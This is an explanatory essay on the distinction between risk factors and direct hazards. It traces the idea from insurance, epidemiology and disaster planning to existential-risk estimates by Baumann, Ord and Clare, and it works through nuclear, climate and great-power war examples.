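# Risk factors and direct hazards in nuclear, climate and AI risk analysis

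## What the terms mean and where they come from

In risk analysis, a direct hazard is an event, process or agent that can cause a given harm through its own mechanism. A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability or severity of a harm that something else brings about. Doctors, insurers, engineers and disaster planners use versions of this distinction. Analysts of nuclear war and climate change use it to describe how a political crisis or a failed harvest can make other dangers worse. Since about 2019, writers on the long-term future have also applied it to catastrophes from which humanity might never recover. Artificial intelligence (AI) might be a risk factor, by making wars, pandemics or other dangers more likely, and it might also be a direct hazard, by causing a catastrophe itself.

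### A fire at the edge of a village

Suppose lightning starts a forest fire at the end of a dry summer, and the wind carries it to a nearby village, where it burns homes and kills villagers. The fire is the *hazard* because it causes the harm. *Exposure* means the people, assets or systems that a hazard can reach, such as the row of houses along the trees. *Vulnerability* means how easily they are harmed and how poorly they cope and recover. The village is vulnerable because it has timber roofs and one narrow road out, and the nearest fire engine is forty minutes away. *Risk* is the potential for harm that hazard, exposure and vulnerability create together, so it exists long before lightning strikes.

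The drought is a *risk factor*. It dries the wood, which makes a lightning strike more likely to start a fire and makes any fire fiercer, but it can't burn down a house by itself. The lightning is an *initiating event*, the engineers' name for whatever starts an accident sequence. Other risk factors don't affect the fire itself. For example, the council increases exposure if it lets a builder put forty new houses under the trees, and vulnerability if it cuts the fire brigade's budget. A firebreak or a lookout tower is a *security factor*, a condition that lowers the probability or severity of the harm.

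The US Forest Service treats wildfire risk as hazard times vulnerability. It divides hazard into likelihood (the chance that a place burns in a given year) and intensity (the energy the fire releases). Intensity depends largely on how much vegetation there is to burn and how it is arranged, so a buildup of dead wood raises the risk even if lightning strikes no more often. The likelihood estimates come from thousands of simulated fire seasons, according to *Understand Risk*, a guide from the Forest Service's wildfire-risk project.

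*Disaster risk*, a page on the UN's PreventionWeb site, defines risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, whereas the foresters count exposure as part of vulnerability. The difference matters little. Because the terms are multiplied, the risk is zero if any of them is zero, as with a fire in an empty valley, where nothing is exposed. The UN definition of vulnerability, given in PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, includes social and economic characteristics as well as physical ones, so poverty can make a household vulnerable just as a timber roof can.

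Climate scientists also divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but not for every kind of risk. In *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) told authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, not to write "flood risk" when they meant only that floods would come more often. The term applies only if the water could harm people or ecosystems. The guidance also warns that the three parts generally do not fit risks that arise from human responses to climate change, such as a policy that fails or an investment that loses its value, because the climate may play no direct part in them. War and new technologies look more like those cases than like a storm, because the people in danger, or others like them, also create the hazard.

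### The history of "risk factor"

The usual history of the term "risk factor" begins in Framingham, Massachusetts, where in 1948 researchers began recruiting 5,209 men and women and following them to see who developed heart disease. According to *Framingham Heart Study* (2025), a timeline from the US National Institutes of Health, the study linked coronary disease to smoking in 1959 and to high blood pressure and high cholesterol in 1961, and the term became popular in 1961. That July, Kannel, Dawber and colleagues (1961) published results from six years of follow-up in *Factors of risk in the development of coronary heart disease*. Kannel (2000), in *The Framingham Study*, claimed that the study had coined the term. Others trace the idea to life insurance, where by 1919 actuaries were scoring each applicant on factors such as build and occupation and adding up the scores. William Rothstein,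 in *The Framingham Heart Study and the Risk Factor*, credited Framingham with bringing this idea into medicine, though without many of the social factors that insurers had used.

Most of this account is wrong, or at least too simple. Jones and Oppenheimer (2017), in *If the Framingham Heart Study Did Not Invent the Risk Factor*, searched digitised journals, newspapers and books for the phrase. They found it in the *New York Times* in 1895, in a report on underwriters who had discussed the bicycle as a risk factor in accident insurance. It had reached medicine by 1922, when a *Lancet* article on injuries in the Royal Air Force listed propeller accidents and accidents while starting cars among the "risk factors". They counted nine uses in medical and public health journals before the Framingham paper, which used the phrase four times in its text without defining it. The insurance connection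 is also uncertain, because Rothstein told Jones that he had not seen the phrase in the early insurance literature.

Framingham gave "risk factor", an old phrase, a prominent place in medicine in 1961, but it came into common use more than a decade later. Jones and Oppenheimer found that the share of articles in PubMed, the main index of medical research, with "risk factor" in the title stayed tiny until the mid-1970s. Because their measure covers only titles, and covers all of medicine, it is compatible with the historian Robert Aronowitz's claim that by 1965 most publications on the epidemiology of heart disease used the term. Heart researchers may well have taken up the phrase earlier than the rest of medicine.

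The meaning of "risk factor" also changed. In finance and insurance, it often meant the risk itself, treated as one item in a calculation, as when a lender charges more interest to cover the chance of not being repaid. The Framingham researchers used it to mean a characteristic of a person that is associated with a higher chance of disease. They wanted to identify likely patients before they fell ill, and a good predictor is enough for that, whether or not it causes the disease. Grey hair, for example, predicts heart attacks to some extent because both become more common with age, but dyeing it doesn't prevent them. Anyone who wants to reduce a risk, rather than just predict it, needs factors that help to cause it.

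The epidemiologist Ernest Wynder had a definition that meets this need in June 1961, a month before the Framingham paper. He called smoking a "causative factor", by which he meant one that raises the risk of a disease and "in the absence of which the disease would occur less frequently". His test is to take the factor away and see what happens to the harm. (On a population scale one can seldom do it literally, which is where most of the difficulties with measurement come from.)

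Disaster planners use a similar idea. UNDRR's *Underlying disaster risk drivers* (2017), an entry in the terminology of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, uses "drivers" and "factors" interchangeably for conditions that raise exposure and vulnerability or reduce the capacity to cope. Its examples include poverty, rapid urbanisation, complex supply chains and epidemics. Read strictly, this definition excludes the drought in the forest, which affects the fire but not the houses. Yet the entry also lists climate change, which brings droughts. The wider sense, in which a risk factor may work by any route, is more useful, and writers on existential risk adopted it.

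### What nuclear and climate analysis contributed

Nuclear analysts mainly contributed a way to trace how a disaster happens. They begin with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe in a reactor or a false alarm in an early-warning system, and ask which safeguards would have to fail, one after another, before anyone was harmed. A *fault tree* works backward from the unwanted outcome to the combinations of events that would produce it. For the village to burn, a fire must start, it must reach the houses, and the brigade must fail to stop it. Analysts can then ask which of these events a given condition makes more likely. The drought affects whether a fire starts and how far it spreads, and the brigade's budget affects whether anyone puts it out.

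"Nuclear risk" itself needs care, because people use the phrase for three different subjects.

- **Nuclear security** concerns theft and sabotage: someone steals material for a bomb, or attacks a power station. The danger comes from people who intend harm and who will look for a way round whatever guards and locks they meet.
- **Nuclear safety** concerns accidents, in which equipment breaks or operators make mistakes and nobody means any harm. Delegates at a conference in Geneva in 1958 had this subject in mind when they welcomed proposals to license the world's reactors and evaluate their "risk factor", in one of the early newspaper uses that Jones and Oppenheimer found.
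- **Nuclear war** concerns governments that fire weapons at one another, whether deliberately or because they have misread a warning.

The three have different hazards and different risk factors, though they can meet in a single chain of events, as when a faulty sensor (a matter of safety) leads a government to believe that an attack is under way. Hostility between two nuclear powers greatly raises the chance of war but barely affects the chance that a cooling pump fails. Similarly, a well-founded estimate of the risk of reactor accidents could not be used to judge how likely a war is.

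UNDRR's *Hazard*, the official UN definition, covers human activities as well as natural processes but expressly excludes armed conflict. It therefore includes a reactor accident but not a nuclear war. The reasons for the exclusion are probably more diplomatic than logical, since the entry refers to the separate body of law that governs conflict. A nuclear exchange kills people through its own mechanism, so the broader definition of a hazard has to include it.

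The term *threat multiplier*, in circulation since 2007, comes from climate security, the study of how a changing climate affects conflict and stability. It means a risk factor that worsens several existing threats at once, and it has long been used in policy documents. The general idea was already decades old by 2007. The concept of a risk factor comes only partly from nuclear and climate work, which offers worked examples and some tools. It draws at least as much on medicine and insurance, and the first essay to build an account of future suffering around it credited disaster prevention.

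### From disasters to the long-term future

That essay was Tobias Baumann's *Risk factors for s-risks* (February 2019), which also appeared on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to reduce future suffering. "S-risks" are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Baumann thought detailed stories about how such suffering might come about were highly speculative, and he proposed looking instead at conditions that would make it more likely or worse, whichever story came true. He gave an example from ordinary disasters. Inadequate government doesn't cause a particular flood or earthquake, but it can impede the response and so increase the damage.

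Baumann listed four such conditions. The first is advanced technology, above all the ability to settle space, which would vastly increase the number of beings who could suffer. The second is a lack of effort at prevention, whether because people are unaware of the danger, do not care, or skimp on safety while racing their competitors. The third is weak security against people who want to do harm, and here he asked how anyone would police powerful autonomous AI agents once they were widespread. The fourth is a polarised world whose factions hold values with little or nothing in common.

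A condition that protects against one harm can promote another, so it makes little sense to call something a risk factor without saying for which harm. Strategists usually worry about weapons that favour the attacker, because governments that have them may be tempted to strike first. In the essay, Baumann suspected that an overwhelming advantage to the *defender* might be the greater concern for s-risks, because nobody could then deter a ruler from cruelty inside his own borders.

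Baumann also guessed that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society can often compensate for a single failing. If few people care about suffering but politics still produces fair compromises, those few may get most of what they want, since much suffering is probably easy to avoid. If values clash bitterly but everyone enforces a few basic rules, the rules may prevent the worst outcomes. When all four factors are present, nothing is left to compensate. The old actuaries made the opposite assumption when they simply added their scores. Baumann's argument is plausible, but he offered no data for it, and it is hard to see what data he could have offered.

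He thanked a colleague, Max Daniel, for the comment that inspired the essay. In 2020 Daniel wrote a paper with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Anders Sandberg that used similar concepts to analyse human extinction. In March of that year the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future. Most later writers take the term *existential risk factor* from Ord.

Ord defined an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum). An *existential catastrophe* is that destruction itself, which could be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia. This is an extremely high bar, as Ord's view of climate change illustrates. In an interview published by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) as *Toby Ord on the precipice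 and humanity's potential futures*, he said he had looked at models of up to about 20 °C of warming. He thought the misery would be immense but substantial parts of the Earth would still be habitable, so he could name no mechanism by which the heat would permanently end civilisation, though he did not rule one out.

An existential risk factor raises the risk of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor lowers it. The EA Forum entry *Existential risk factor* defines both by their effect on probability alone, whereas Baumann also counted effects on magnitude. The difference might matter for a collapse, though it hardly matters for extinction, which has no degrees. In the interview, a host suggested that a much smaller population could lose some of its chance of ever leaving the planet. Ord replied that if the chance fell by half, the event would be half as bad as an outright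 existential catastrophe.

Ord said that some intuitive version of the idea had been "floating around for a long time" and that he wanted to make it precise. One can divide the total risk that humanity faces this century by cause, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI. One can also ask how much the total would fall if some condition vanished, and Ord's leading example was war between great powers. This second approach applies Wynder's test to humanity as a whole. The reduction is measured in the same unit as the risk from an asteroid, so anyone can compare the two.

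Ord had a practical reason for wanting the comparison. He had noticed that among people who worry about existential risk, someone who works on asteroids gets admiration, while someone who works on peace between the United States and China gets a polite nod. Yet he put the risk from asteroids far below one per cent a century, and the contribution of great-power war well above that. He also called the idea "a dangerous observation". Better education is presumably an existential security factor, as are many other things people already value. People could easily relabel their favourite cause and carry on as before, while neglected work on specific dangers went undone. A factor might be real but too small to bother with, or large but already the business of millions of people, and someone has to estimate its size to find out which.

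## How to tell a risk factor from a direct hazard

Analysts have to establish that something is a risk factor before they estimate its size. Two tests help, and both start from a named harm, such as a million deaths or human extinction. Under the *mechanism test*, something is a direct hazard for that harm if it could produce the harm through its own mechanism. Under the *removal test*, which follows Wynder, it is a risk factor if removing it would lower the chance or severity of the same harm from other sources.

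"Through its own mechanism" can't mean "without help", because a forest fire needs wood and air, and a bomb needs a city under it. A workable reading is that the route from the thing to the harm doesn't run through some other hazard. Flames reach the villagers directly, whereas the drought burns their houses only by way of the fire. (A drought can also empty the village well. If the harm in question is death from thirst, the drought is the hazard.)

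Whether something is a risk factor or a direct hazard therefore depends on the harm being considered. A war between great powers easily passes the mechanism test for millions of deaths, but Ord classed it as a risk factor for extinction in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. He reasoned that without the threat of such a war, governments would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, and so be better able to deal with other dangers. A nuclear war might also be a direct hazard for extinction, if its smoke blocked enough sunlight for long enough to starve everyone. Climate modellers would have to work out whether it could, since a definition can't settle that.

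Something can be both a direct hazard and a risk factor. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives an example from aviation. A terrorist attack on one airport forced planes to divert to another, on Tenerife. The extra planes crowded the airport so badly that taxiing and departing aircraft could no longer keep to separate routes, and two of them collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history. The attack was a direct hazard at the first airport and a risk factor for the collision at the second. Ord lists climate change among the threats that might themselves destroy humanity's potential, and says it is probably also a risk factor. AI may be both as well.

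### Causes and markers

Many apparent risk factors for war could be mere markers, which predict war without causing it, as grey hair predicts heart attacks. Governments sometimes fly embassy staff home shortly before fighting starts. A statistician could use the flights to predict wars, but banning the flights would probably not prevent any, because the same crisis causes both the flights and the war.

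The philosopher J. L. Mackie met this problem in his 1974 book *The Cement of the Universe*. He held that people ordinarily think of a cause as something "necessary in the circumstances": both events happened, and without the first the second would not have. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a set of university notes, he had to concede that common causes are a problem for this account. To apply the removal test properly, one has to leave the crisis as it is, cancel the diplomats' flights, and ask whether the war still comes. Arguing that there would have been no war if the diplomats had stayed, because their staying would have meant there was no crisis, is reasoning backward from the flights to the crisis. The flights may still be a cause as well as a marker, if the other side takes them as a sign of an imminent attack and strikes first.

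An experimenter can often identify a cause by comparison. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gave the example of blue litmus paper that turns red when dipped in a liquid. If nothing else that might matter has changed, the dipping is at least part of the cause. If two things changed together, the experimenter learns only that at least one of them was part of the cause. Analysts of human extinction can't make this comparison because human extinction has never happened. They can study the parts of a possible path to extinction that have occurred, such as false alarms and pandemics, but they must reason about the rest.

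### Triggers and background conditions

Mackie's main example in 1965 was a house fire that investigators conclude was caused by a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It wasn't sufficient either, because the house wouldn't have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie called the short circuit an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", or an INUS condition.

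In symbols, let A be the short circuit, and let X be everything else that had to accompany it, including the inflammable material and the lack of a sprinkler. Let Y cover all the other combinations that would have burned the house, such as the one with the oil stove. The house catches fire if and only if

(A and X) or Y

and neither A nor X is enough alone. "Necessary" is slightly too strong here, since some other spark might have combined with the same X. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, gives the 1974 version of the theory, which has "non-redundant" instead.

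Mackie wrote about combinations of conditions that guarantee a result, while a risk factor only makes a result more likely. The two ideas are compatible if the conditions in each combination come and go by chance. A drought, for example, supplies one condition in several combinations, so while it lasts, fewer other conditions are needed to complete any of them.

The inflammable material and the missing sprinkler are INUS conditions too, so the formula doesn't distinguish the trigger from the background. Mackie was willing to call some causes "triggering" and others "predisposing", but he thought it "quite arbitrary" to rank one as main and another as secondary when the result needed both. He also thought that the choice of cause depends on a comparison, which he called the *causal field*. Suppose a man who has been exposed to radiation develops skin cancer. The radiation may explain why he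 has it now when he didn't before, but it can't explain why he has it when other men with the same exposure don't. That must be due to something else, perhaps in his constitution. Similarly, investigators of a nuclear war might blame a false alarm if they asked why the war began on a Tuesday, but they might blame the political crisis in which the alarm occurred if they asked why it led to war when earlier alarms had not.

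Philosophers have long disputed whether there is a real line between causes and conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* still lists this among the field's basic questions. *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) reports that most philosophers follow John Stuart Mill, who thought that only practical interests could separate the two. It proposes a principled answer instead, based on a trade-off between abstraction (roughly, leaving out detail) and stability (roughly, holding true when circumstances vary). The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré also rejected Mill's view. According to a book review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, they denied that every necessary factor has an equal claim to be "the cause". Theories of this kind tend to pick as the cause whatever departs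 from the normal. Oxygen is a background condition in a house fire, but investigators would blame it for a fire in a chamber that engineers had meant to keep oxygen-free.

The distinction between a risk factor and a direct hazard is partly real. A short circuit happens at a particular moment, while the sprinkler may have been missing for years, and that difference matters to anyone deciding when to act. But the timing of a cause has no bearing on its importance. Mill and Mackie seem right about that, and people mostly blame whichever cause surprised them.

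Prevention depends more on how many of the dangerous combinations include the factor. Sweets cause tooth decay, but Mackie observed that teeth decay in other ways too, so removing sweets would not prevent all decay. The yellow fever virus is part of every combination that produces yellow fever, so removing it prevents the disease. Prevention also depends on whether something else would take the factor's place, because a factor can cause a disaster and still fail the removal test if a substitute would have caused it anyway. Mackie discussed a crime by two gang members, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent others if they had not gone. Smith and Jones caused the crime, but removing them would not have prevented it, whereas removing the gang would have.

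### Two schemes built on the distinction

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) complained that researchers on existential risk had concentrated on hazards large enough to wipe out humanity directly. They analysed existential risk in terms of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, as disaster planners do with other risks. They wrote that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", and defined exposure as the interface between the two, which is vaguer than the usual sense.

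Liu and colleagues' main claim was that an existential hazard is sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary. A society with deep enough weaknesses might succumb to a minor shock, or to many minor shocks that nobody notices at the time, though they accepted that a vulnerability can't become a catastrophe without some shock. In support, they cited historians who describe civilisations that seemed stable for a long time and then fell suddenly. Those collapses were local, and people elsewhere carried on. Liu and colleagues pointed out that once-separate civilisations have now merged, which is a reason to worry but doesn't show that a modern collapse would be permanent.

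They also sorted vulnerabilities by origin. Some are part of being human, such as the constant need for food and air. Others arise from omission, as when nobody builds a defence against asteroids, or from negligence, as when farmers across the world rely on the same few staple crops. Governments create some on purpose. A nuclear power that keeps its missiles ready to launch on warning accepts a higher risk of accidental war in return for a stronger deterrent. Exposure can also be deliberate. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans and encouraged residents to return, although it knew the city was still unsafe.

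The categories overlap, and AI appears in the chapter under all three: as a technology that poses a hazard, as an intended vulnerability (when misaligned), and as an indirect exposure. The scheme is therefore more useful for finding places to intervene than for classifying dangers. UNDRR later took a similar approach. According to Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, a 2023 UNDRR report looked for hazards that could start a global catastrophe when combined with the right vulnerabilities and exposures.

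Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divided the path to extinction into stages. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from happening, *response* keeps it from becoming global, and *resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. A danger has to get past all three, so they wrote its probability of causing extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. To take invented numbers, if c is 10 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 2 per cent, then p is 0.1 per cent. Halving any of the three halves p, so the best target is whichever is cheapest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100 per cent, because the damage is global almost as soon as the asteroid lands. Governments would do better to work on deflecting it or on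 securing the food supply.

In this scheme, a risk factor weakens the defences against many dangers, whether or not it could cause extinction itself. A regional war that never spreads can still damage international cooperation and so raise g for the next pandemic. The scheme makes the removal test more precise, because one can ask which of the three probabilities would fall, and for which dangers. It also covers slow changes that have no trigger, such as growing specialisation and global interdependence, which might weaken resilience.

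The formula has limits, some of which its inventors pointed out. It leaves out interactions between the layers, such as when travel restrictions slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. It applies only to extinction, so it doesn't cover a permanent dystopia. It also doesn't show whether people should work on particular dangers or on the factors behind many of them, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called an open question.

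### Four hard cases

**A false missile alarm.** An alarm kills nobody, so it fails the mechanism test for mass death. It isn't quite a risk factor either, because it is a single event, and would be the initiating event of any war that followed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treated a nuclear war of this kind as one danger that starts with the alarm. They classed it as an accident that grows through "leverage", since a few people at the top of a chain of command can release enormous force. A warning system's *tendency* to give false alarms, however, is a lasting condition, and it passes the removal test. How much removing it would help depends on the launch policy. A false alarm is far less dangerous if a government waits for nuclear explosions on its own soil before it fires back. Other safeguards also matter. Wiblin and colleagues relate a US airman's claim, from Ord's book, that during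 a false alarm in 1962 two airmen had orders to run to another launch site and shoot a lieutenant there if he kept refusing to call off his launch.

When a drought hits a divided country, the drought is a direct hazard for deaths from hunger, and the division is a risk factor if it stops food from reaching the other side. For deaths in a civil war, the armed factions are the direct hazard, and the drought is at most a risk factor, perhaps because herders and farmers fight over the remaining wells. Civil war ruins harvests but doesn't affect rainfall, so a researcher who measures drought by failed crops may mistake an effect of the war for a cause of it. Measuring drought by rainfall avoids that mistake.

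**A poorly guarded stock of fissile material.** Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium used to make nuclear weapons. It can't destroy a city until someone steals it and builds a bomb, and the bomb is then the direct hazard. The material is like the yellow fever virus, because no terrorist could build a nuclear bomb if there were none anywhere. Poor guarding is more like the Smith and Jones case. If twenty warehouses are equally easy to rob, a better lock on one may only send the thieves to another, but the same lock could make a great difference if the other nineteen were already secure. Plutonium in a warehouse is a direct hazard for smaller harms, such as the poisoning of a careless worker.

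**A collapse of trust in public information.** Liu and colleagues listed distrust of governments and the media as a cultural vulnerability because it undermines disaster response. In a pandemic, the virus is what kills people, but it kills more of them if half the population ignores official advice. So if the harm is deaths, the loss of trust fails the mechanism test and passes the removal test. The result may differ if the harm is an existential catastrophe, which need not involve extinction. A society that had permanently lost the ability to agree on basic facts might be unable to correct its mistakes, and that loss could itself be a large part of the catastrophe. This idea is speculative, and trust has recovered before.

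The removal test is harder to apply to trust than it looks, because an analyst has to say how distrust would disappear before asking what would happen if it did. Citizens may distrust their government because it lies to them, in which case their distrust is partly a sign of bad government. A campaign that restored their trust without making officials more honest could then leave them worse off.

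## How the size of a risk factor is defined

Ord measures a risk factor by comparing two worlds. One is the world as it is, and the other is the same world with the factor at the lowest level that humanity could achieve. The size of the factor is the difference between the probabilities of an existential catastrophe in the two:

size = P(catastrophe | present level) − P(catastrophe | lowest achievable level)

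The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 12 per cent, and would be 10 per cent if every government were as honest as a government can realistically be. Corruption then contributes 2 percentage points. For a security factor, the difference between the risk at its present level and the risk at its highest achievable level is how much risk humanity could still remove by strengthening it.

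In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord described a cruder version, in which someone presses a button that rules out war between great powers for the coming century. This version will usually give a larger answer than the formula, because it reduces the factor to zero rather than only as far as people could realistically reduce it.

A direct hazard gets the same treatment. Asteroids contribute whatever the total would fall by if no asteroid could ever hit the Earth, so their figure and the one for war are both in percentage points of the same total. (The contributions needn't add up to the total, because they overlap.)

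Percentage points are comparable only if the catastrophes behind them are about equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, defends that assumption by arguing that a permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but that this difference is small compared with the gap between either outcome and a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. Whether the assumption is safe depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, wrote that it isn't completely clear what the notion amounts to. She discusses, among other choices, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. The harms are nearly equal if the definition covers only extinction, but if it also covers large partial losses, a percentage point from one source may represent much more harm than one from another.

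### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists use a similar measure called the *attributable fraction*, which is the share of a risk that would disappear if one removed the factor and all else stayed the same. For smoking and lung cancer, it is the share of lung cancer that would disappear if nobody smoked. The attributable fraction depends on p, the share of the population that has the factor, and on the relative risk, RR, which is the risk among people with the factor divided by the risk among people without it. Epidemiologists call people with the factor "exposed", which is not what disaster planners mean by exposure.

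Let r be the risk among people without the factor. People with the factor have a risk of RR × r, so the average over the whole population is

(1 − p) × r + p × RR × r = r × [1 + p(RR − 1)]

If nobody had the factor, everyone's risk would be r. Removing it therefore lowers the average by r × p(RR − 1). Dividing this drop by the average gives

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

The r cancels, so one can work out the share without knowing how common the disease is.

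Suppose 30 per cent of the people in a town smoke and smoking triples the risk of some disease. Then p is 0.3 and RR is 3, so the attributable fraction is 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5 per cent. Counting cases gives the same answer. If the town has 1,000 people and 1 per cent of non-smokers get the disease, seven of the 700 non-smokers and nine of the 300 smokers will get it, which makes 16 cases. If nobody smoked, there would be ten. Smoking therefore accounts for six of the 16 cases, because three of the nine smokers who fell ill would have got the disease anyway.

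Multiplying the fraction by the total risk gives an absolute measure like Ord's. In the town, 37.5 per cent of the 1.6 per cent total is 0.6 percentage points. The button would lower the risk by this amount, because the attributable fraction compares the town with one where nobody smokes. If the best achievable policy would still leave 10 per cent of people smoking, the risk would fall only to 1.2 per cent, and smoking's contribution on Ord's measure would be 0.4 percentage points.

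The formula works only if smoking causes all of the extra disease and isn't partly a marker for another cause, such as work in an asbestos factory.

The conversion matters because a factor can account for a large share of a negligible risk. In the interview, Ord considered a hypothetical 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, which would make some other risk ten times as likely. Humanity has only one coming century, so p here is the probability that the factor occurs rather than a share of people. With p at 0.05 and RR at 10, extreme climate change would account for 31 per cent of the other risk. If that risk is extinction from a natural pandemic, which Ord put at about 1 in 10,000 a century, the contribution is only about 1 in 32,000. Ord doubted that combinations of this kind could add much. He thought climate change would matter more if it made the largest risks slightly worse.

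### Ord's guesses

In 2020 Ord put the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He guessed that eliminating great-power war would remove about a tenth of that risk, or 1 in 60. He put the direct existential risk over the same period at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI, roughly AI whose aims conflict with humanity's.

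Great-power war therefore contributes about 17 times as much as Ord's figure for nuclear war. Most of that contribution must come from something other than nuclear war, such as the lost cooperation and extra weapons that Ord attributed to the threat of war.

He put the direct risk from climate change at about 0.1 per cent. He could name no mechanism for it, so this figure mostly covers the chance that the models are missing one. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had existed for almost four decades before anyone thought of nuclear winter, the idea that smoke from burning cities could block out the sun. He put climate change as a risk factor at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. He described it as a "stressor" on relations within and between countries, which uses up governments' willingness to cooperate and the time of people who might otherwise work on other dangers.

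Ord suggested that the second figure might be large if moderate warming strained institutions enough to raise the biggest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. On his numbers those two risks total about 13 per cent, so the strain would add around 1.2 percentage points, slightly above the top of his range. The discrepancy doesn't matter much, because he called his figures "very rough". He also said that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk thought climate change a much bigger danger than he did, largely because of its effect on other risks.

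In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed the estimates for direct risks he had made four years earlier. He judged that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up, while the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had moved that far. He didn't revise his figures for risk factors either.

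Ord lowered his estimate of the climate risk for two reasons. Emissions were heading between the lower two of the four standard emissions pathways used by climate scientists. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C to one of 2.5 to 4 °C. Ord called the first change causal, because people's actions had lowered the risk, and the second evidential, because the risk had been lower all along and researchers had only just learned this. Estimates of a risk factor can change in the same two ways. If war's estimated contribution fell from 1.7 points to 1, diplomats might have made the world safer, or analysts might have concluded that war had always been less dangerous than they thought.

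On nuclear war, Ord cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals. He also cited the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of funding for nuclear peace and arms reduction work. In his book he had written that a war between great powers seemed "almost unthinkable" that decade. If hostility between them has risen but its lowest achievable level hasn't, the contribution of great-power war has presumably risen too, although Ord didn't say so.

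### Building an estimate from its parts

Ord gave his figure for great-power war as a single guess. Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022), tried to build an estimate step by step in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*. He traced the routes by which rivalry among the United States, China, India and Russia could end in an existential catastrophe, and assigned a probability to most of the steps. He did much of the work at Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, and talked to about 20 experts.

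Clare describes three kinds of route to the catastrophe. Tension between the powers could make other dangers worse even if they never fought. A war could cause the catastrophe directly, through nuclear weapons or weapons not yet invented. Civilisation could also survive the war but succumb to something that followed it.

Clare's estimate for the third kind was very small. The winner of a war might use better surveillance to impose its values on the whole world for ever. Clare put the chance of a global totalitarian takeover after a war at 1 per cent, and the chance that such a regime would be permanent at 1 per cent, which gives a combined chance of 1 in 10,000 if a war occurs. A second disaster might also strike while humanity was still weak. He thought this about equally unlikely, because the war would have to kill almost everyone but leave some survivors.

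More than 99 per cent of the risk in Clare's model comes from future weapons. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, or about 3 per cent of the world's population, so a war would have to be about 30 times as severe to kill everyone. Clare thought a war that deadly would take weapons, strategies or a scale of fighting unlike anything in past wars. He estimated the risk from new weapons both for a century with a great-power war and for a century without one.

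| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents transformative new weapons | over 50% | over 50% |
| Someone uses them, if they exist | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

The two columns give the figures for the removal test. Using 50 per cent for the first step and the midpoint of every range (a crude choice, given how wide the ranges are), the chance of a catastrophe from new weapons is about 0.7 per cent without a war and 3.2 per cent with one. Clare put the chance of a serious, direct war between great powers before 2100 at about 35 per cent. Multiplying 35 per cent by 3.2 per cent gives a 1.1 per cent chance of a war and a catastrophe in the same century. But some of those catastrophes would have happened without the war, just as three of the nine smokers would have fallen ill anyway. Subtracting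 those leaves about 0.9 percentage points. Clare's own total for great-power war before 2100 was between 1 and 2 per cent.

Clare left the first kind of route, international tension, out of the model because he couldn't tell whether its overall effect was good or bad. Hostile governments find it harder to agree on treaties, and they take more risks to get new weapons first. But they may invest more in defences. A divided world may also be safer in some respects, because countries that don't coordinate are less likely to make the same mistake at once. Clare suggested that Covid-19 could have been worse if every country had adopted a policy like the United States did.

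This omission matters when comparing Clare's estimate with Ord's. Clare remarked that his 1 to 2 per cent "lines up nicely" with Ord's figure, which is 1 in 60 and falls within that range. But Ord attributed his figure mainly to the poorer cooperation and extra weapon-building that come with the threat of war, which are largely effects of tension. Clare counted almost nothing except what weapons would do once used. If both are right about the effects they considered, great-power rivalry could contribute well more than either figure, or less than either if tension does more good than harm. Clare also knew Ord's figure before publishing his own, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

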